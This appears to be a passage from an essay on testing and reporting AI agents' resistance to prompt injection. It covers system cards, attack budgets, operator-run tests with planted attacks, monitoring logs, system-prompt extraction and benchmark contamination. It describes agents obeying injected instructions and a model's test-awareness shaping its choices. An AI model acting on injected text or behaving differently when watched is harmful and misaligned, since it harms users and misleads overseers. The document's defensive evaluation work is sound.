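The Fable 5.1 card includes much of this list. It gives the number of scenarios and tries, where the attacks came from, the share of requests that older models answered, and success rates by both try and scenario. It leaves out the system prompts, the results for individual scenarios, and the intervals. Results by scenario would show whether the 9.26% came from moderate weakness in all 31 broken scenarios or near-total failure in a few.

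A robustness figure can depend heavily on model settings. Gray Swan found that it had mislabelled some results in Anthropic's earlier cards. Runs of Claude 5 models marked "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. In the corrected computer-use results, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of tries without thinking and 0.18% with it, so the wrong label could mislead a customer who turns thinking off to save money.

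The attack budget can matter even more. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' disclosures cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns. OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent figures.

NIST's AI 800-2, a draft released for public comment in January 2026, gives more general guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Most of the list above is ordinary good practice of that kind. A report on an injection test also needs to state the attack budget, since most benchmarks involve no attacker. It needs to explain how the system prompts were selected too, since the claim usually concerns other developers' applications.

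### Testing one's own agent

An operator can learn more from a few hundred runs on its own agent than from any of these published figures. The system prompt and tools are fixed, so the operator only has to vary the tasks and the attacks.

The test should use a copy of the agent with the same system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards, connected to dummy accounts that record a payment or an email instead of sending it. The copy needs realistic contents, including a fake credential, because some of Isbarov and colleagues' attacks failed in simulation when there was no credential to steal. Realism may also affect the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a review of Anthropic's latest audits, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.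 Those audits did not concern injection, and Anthropic gave little indication of how the belief changed behaviour.

The operator then lists every place where text from outsiders can enter, such as emails, attachments, web pages, tool results and stored memory, and every action that would do real damage. After checking that the agent can do its ordinary work, the operator places attacks at each entry point. Attacks that have worked elsewhere are an easy place to start, but somebody should also adapt them to this agent. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for that mixture of tasks and attacks is probably below 1%. Running one attack 300 times on one email would not justify the same conclusion about other emails.

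A rule in the system prompt does not replace such a test. The security vendor Reco found that an agent for managing customer records followed an injected instruction that its system prompt prohibited. Reco ran 431 tests on Claude Fable, about a seventh of the possible combinations of ten agent configurations, 99 scenarios and three kinds of entry point, and gave the model a low overall risk score of 0.044. That score could be low even if one configuration did badly, so an operator would want to see the results for the configuration most like its own.

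### Retesting and monitoring

A local test result applies only until something in the agent changes. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts for two versions of Fable and shows that Anthropic rewrote even the instructions on bullet points. A new model can require changes to an operator's prompt as well. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists differences in behaviour from earlier models. Its topics include approval rules and instructions written for older models, both of which could affect whether an injected request leads to an action.

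An operator should keep a set of attacks and rerun it after any change to the model, system prompt, tools or safeguards. Suppose 6 of 200 attacks succeed under the old prompt and 14 under the new one, with three succeeding under both. The new prompt then stops three attacks that used to work and lets through 11 that didn't, so 14 outcomes have changed even though the net increase is only eight. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the operator should run more attacks before drawing a firm conclusion about the overall rate. It can read the 11 newly successful attacks immediately and look for a common cause.

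Safeguards also need testing in the system where they will be used, because their effect can vary with the model and its settings. Anthropic's classifiers prevented nearly four fifths of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in both coding tests, but only 7% of the stronger attacker's successes on Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking turned off.

Monitoring covers attacks and tasks that the operator didn't think of. Useful records include the source of each piece of outside text, every tool call, the model that answered, and any action a safeguard blocked. Software or a person can then look for actions that weren't needed for the user's request, such as sending a message to a new address when the user asked only for a summary. A month without an alert is weak evidence of safety, since there may have been no attacks, or the monitor may have missed them. The operator can check the monitor by planting harmless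 test injections and counting how many it catches.

### Publishing contexts without spoiling the test

Publishing a test in full makes its result easier to check, but it also makes the test easier to beat. Developers may train on the published contexts, either deliberately or by accident when they collect web data, and attackers can practise on them. Gray Swan's stronger attacker had trained on the 40 coding scenarios it faced, and it succeeded in 38 of them. Anthropic kept its 110 browser environments out of training so that the model would not have seen them before.

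A system prompt may not stay secret for long, though. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a hacker extracted 953,659 characters of system prompt and tool definitions from Anthropic's coding agent a little over two hours after Fable 5.2 launched. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a hidden prompt to stop attacks.

Evaluators can split one random sample of contexts in two, publish one half with full results, and keep the text of the other half private. For the private half, they can publish descriptions and success counts and let an independent auditor read the text. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, to prove later that they used the same contexts. If the two halves start with similar attack success rates, but a year later a new model has a rate of 1% on the public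 half and 6% on the private half, its developer has probably tuned it to the published contexts. The private figure is then the better guide to other deployments, as long as its contexts stay private.
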